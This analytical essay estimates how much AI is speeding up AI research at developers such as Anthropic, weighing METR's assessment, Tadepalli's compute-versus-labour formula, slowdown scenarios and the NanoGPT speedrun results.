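Researchers now disagree mainly about whether AI can replace the extra experiments that a developer would have run with more chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal post on METR's assessment, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to help to double the overall pace of progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.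 Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the necessary increase in labour at about tenfold today, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's employees report a similar number. Those using the company's best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

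Self-reported gains from AI have been unreliable. In a July 2026 page on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about fourfold for Mythos Preview and twofold in one of its own studies, and notes that both sources urge caution. Anthropic has also reported that Mythos led its staff to merge eight times as much code, but more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research.

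Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic's chips deserve much of the credit METR gives to its AI. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to double its research compute too. Software progress then doubles, with labour responsible for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by these shares attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. With no extra compute, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive (2^(1/0.55)) to double the pace of software progress.

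Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. He also quotes Anthropic staff who describe trying many more ideas at once, including one who said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. His calculation assumes that extra compute doesn't become more expensive as Anthropic uses more of it, which is doubtful because the company has paid high prices for short-term capacity. But by his estimate, AI would account for the full 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose 2.5-fold with every doubling.

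Anthropic's accounts give his argument only modest support. Its research compute spending grew 4.9-fold, only a little faster than the roughly fourfold average growth in its total compute spending in 2024 and 2025. By Tadepalli's formula, the difference would raise the pace of software progress by about 10% over a year (1.22^0.45). The true effect could be larger, because spending figures can miss a shift from training runs to experiments. On these numbers, though, compute contributed about as much as usual, and something else produced most of the acceleration.

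A compute slowdown would reduce that usual contribution. The next table applies the formula to a developer that has made steady progress while its research compute grew fourfold a year.

| Growth in research compute | Pace after one year | Pace after two years | Extra labour growth needed to keep the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1.8-fold a year | 70% | 49% | 1.9-fold a year |
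| No growth | 54% | 29% | 3.1-fold a year |

The middle columns overstate the slowdown somewhat, because slower progress leaves more of the easy ideas to find later. The last column shows how AI could compensate. If researchers' productivity doubled within a few months in 2026 and kept rising at that rate, it would make up for even a complete stop in the growth of research compute.

The formula assumes that labour can always substitute for compute, which may be wrong. A researcher who can write ten times as many experiments gains little if every chip is already in use. Choosing experiments better and learning more from small ones would help, but some ideas need a large test because methods that work on small models can fail on big ones. If research needs labour and compute in roughly fixed proportions, adding labour alone soon stops helping.

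Small-scale research shows that better methods can greatly speed up training on fixed hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on the same type of machine. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times as fast, a five- to sixfold gain per year over roughly two years. However, the runs take minutes, so each experiment uses far less compute than one at a leading developer.

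AI systems had contributed little of this by mid-2026. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs, starting from an already highly optimised record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%, so they would have achieved more with the same budget, assuming further gains hadn't become harder to find. Anthropic's internal models are newer and may do much better, but METR was told that AI still speeds up research there mainly by assisting people.

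METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Tadepalli interprets the finding to mean that experiment compute won't hold Anthropic back because the company can buy more. If that's right, we can learn little from METR's finding about what would happen if limits on power, chips or financing stopped the company from buying more.

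Even if developers couldn't add chips, progress could sustain itself if AI labour grew fast enough. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers gives a rough threshold. In this version, labour has 67% of the weight in research and compute has 33%, and λ/β is again 0.95. With experiment compute fixed, algorithmic progress speeds up only if research labour grows more than 1.57 times as fast as algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale (1 ÷ (0.67 × 0.95)). Each doubling of efficiency would therefore have to roughly triple the useful research labour that the same chips provide.

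Doubling efficiency lets a developer run about twice as many copies of a model of the same ability, which isn't enough to triple useful labour. The developer could instead use the gain to build a more capable model, and one better researcher may be worth several average ones. Whether that would be enough depends on how much a model's research improves with its ability, which nobody has measured well.
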